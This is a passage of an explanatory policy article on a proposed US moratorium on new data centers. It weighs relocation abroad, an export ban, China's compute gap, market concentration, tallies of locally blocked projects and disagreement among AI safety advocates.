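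Southeast Asian countries want more data centers. The region has more than 2,000, and the International Energy Agency expects their energy demand to more than double in five years, Fortune (2026) reported in June. But a speaker at a Fortune forum in Macau in September said demand far exceeded supply in Asia as well, and John Taylor of the architecture firm Gensler described "a lot of pushback" in many parts of the world, according to Fortune (2026). A company that left Ohio to escape opposition might face it again in Europe or Australia. It would also need time to find land and power, so moving abroad would help more in a long pause than in a short one.

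The sponsors of the Moratorium Act included an export ban to address relocation, and at first it would probably apply to all four countries. Without the ban, chipmakers could sell abroad the chips they would have sold at home, and the halt would mostly change where AI companies do their computing.

The ban has a possible gap, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design. If the commerce secretary blocked only shipments leaving American ports, a chip could go straight from Taiwan to the Emirates. To prevent that, the government would probably have to apply its existing controls on foreign-made products that use American technology.

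### Would China gain?

China has received about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022, compared with 72 percent for the United States. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The United States has about seven times China's capacity, so it could stop building for a year and keep most of its advantage. If China's capacity grew 2.5-fold in that year, the United States would still have nearly three times as much. If the pause continued and China kept growing at that rate, it would catch up a little over two years after the pause began. That growth rate is only an assumption, since China has trouble getting advanced chips. But the calculation suggests that the objection about China is fairly weak against a one-year pause and strong against an indefinite one.

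The American lead over China is smaller in models than in compute. Openly downloadable models, led by GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, are six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In an Epoch AI test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A pause that slowed American companies for half a year could therefore let Chinese developers nearly catch up, unless they depend on following American research.

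Sanders hopes the export ban will prevent this by pushing other governments to adopt safeguards. That could work on countries that need American chips, but it would be less effective on China, where the Horinger data center runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. China might still agree to a slowdown because it also feared the technology, but the ban would not force it to.

### Protection for companies that already have computers

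A halt could also protect the largest companies from competition. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If nobody could build, these companies' data centers would become more valuable, and a new company could only rent from them.

Those five companies would also lose their own expansion plans, which include most of the sites in the table, and their trade association unsurprisingly opposes a moratorium. Companies that rent much of their compute might suffer more. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July through September 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year. During a halt, the companies it rents from could raise prices or keep the computers for their own models. A law could limit this by regulating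 rents or access, but that would be a large new job for the government.

### What local opposition has stopped so far

Communities have already blocked or delayed many data centers without a national law. Data Center Watch counts both blocked and delayed projects, and its figures appear in Fortune (2026), its own *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Two other trackers, Heatmap Pro and Relae, count only cancellations. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports Heatmap Pro's figures, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) cites Relae.

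| Period | Tracker | Outcome | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| All of 2025 | Heatmap Pro | Canceled | At least 25 | 4,700 MW |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

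The trackers' counts cannot be added together, because the trackers use different definitions and a project that stalls in one quarter may stall again in the next. Cancellations have clearly increased. Heatmap Pro found six in 2024, and Relae found seven in the third quarter of 2025 and 16 a year later. Of those 16, local governments formally denied seven and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five.

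The 4,700 MW canceled in 2025 is less than 5 percent of the 106,000 MW that analysts at BloombergNEF expect American data centers to need by 2035, but almost half of the roughly 10,000 MW that all the world's AI chips needed in January 2026. At New Carlisle's cost per megawatt, the $64 billion in canceled projects would have paid for about 2,000 MW. Some of these projects might have failed anyway for lack of a customer or a grid connection.

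None of this has visibly slowed the growth of AI. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the compute sold each quarter kept growing about 2.5-fold a year through mid-2026. The effect may come later, since many of the canceled projects would not have opened until 2027 or 2028.

The counts also do not show how many developers built somewhere else. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line to Mississippi, where it would affect the same people's air and water. The institute argues that only a national moratorium can stop companies from moving to the next district. That is a good argument against relying on local refusals to slow AI. A town that refuses a data center to protect its farmland may not care whether it is built elsewhere.

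The institute wants its moratorium to be "time-bound," yet it cites the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill as a strong example. A fixed end date would remove much of the risk posed by a deadlocked Congress, but it would also let companies wait for the moratorium to end instead of accepting regulation.

### Where AI safety advocates disagree

When Bernie Sanders's office announced the bill, it cited a 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. If the companies refused, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter did not ask anyone to stop building data centers, so it supports the bill only indirectly.

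Some AI safety writers want AI development to slow down but oppose the data center moratorium. They expect companies to keep training models on the computers they have while preparing power supplies for later. They also worry that when the moratorium ends, companies could install several years' worth of better chips at once and suddenly produce models that nobody had prepared for. In their view, a pause helps only if researchers and governments do safety work during it, and the moratorium does not fund any of that work.

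They also worry that a bill from Sanders could make AI safety look like a left-wing environmental cause, because many people oppose data centers over their use of water and electricity. That might turn Republicans against more useful rules, though this looks less likely now that Republicans such as Josh Hawley have endorsed a moratorium.

Other safety advocates think slowing down is among the most reliable ways to reduce the danger, even if the available methods are crude. A delay of six months or a year could give researchers more time and leave some important decisions to the next president. Even a failed bill could make it easier for Congress to discuss a pause.

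Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards and has received $20 million from Anthropic. He sees the moratorium as the likely alternative if the White House's plan for light regulation fails. "Plan B is Bernie at the moment," he said, as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. His remark suggests that the bill could help people who don't want it to pass, because it makes moderate regulation look better to the industry.

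Criticism has also come from the left. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centers "a tempting shortcut" and argues that the real task is to build democratic oversight of how AI develops. The sponsors would probably agree about the task, since their bill would require federal review of AI products, but they think Congress will not act without pressure.

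Buttigieg, Murphy and Khanna favor rules on AI models, which would apply to the data centers that a construction pause leaves running. A government could also enforce these rules quickly, because a company can stop training a model without abandoning a building. In the summer of 2026, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had temporarily paused some of its training, according to Axios.

It is hard to know what a company is training, because a model is much easier to hide than a data center campus the size of a town. Some safety writers would therefore use data centers to enforce rules on models. They want a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with inspectors monitoring large data centers to check that countries comply. A national law could start smaller, for example by requiring the owners of the largest sites to report very large training runs. The quarterly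 reports in the Moratorium Act mostly cover power, water, money and jobs, so regulators would learn little from them about the models.
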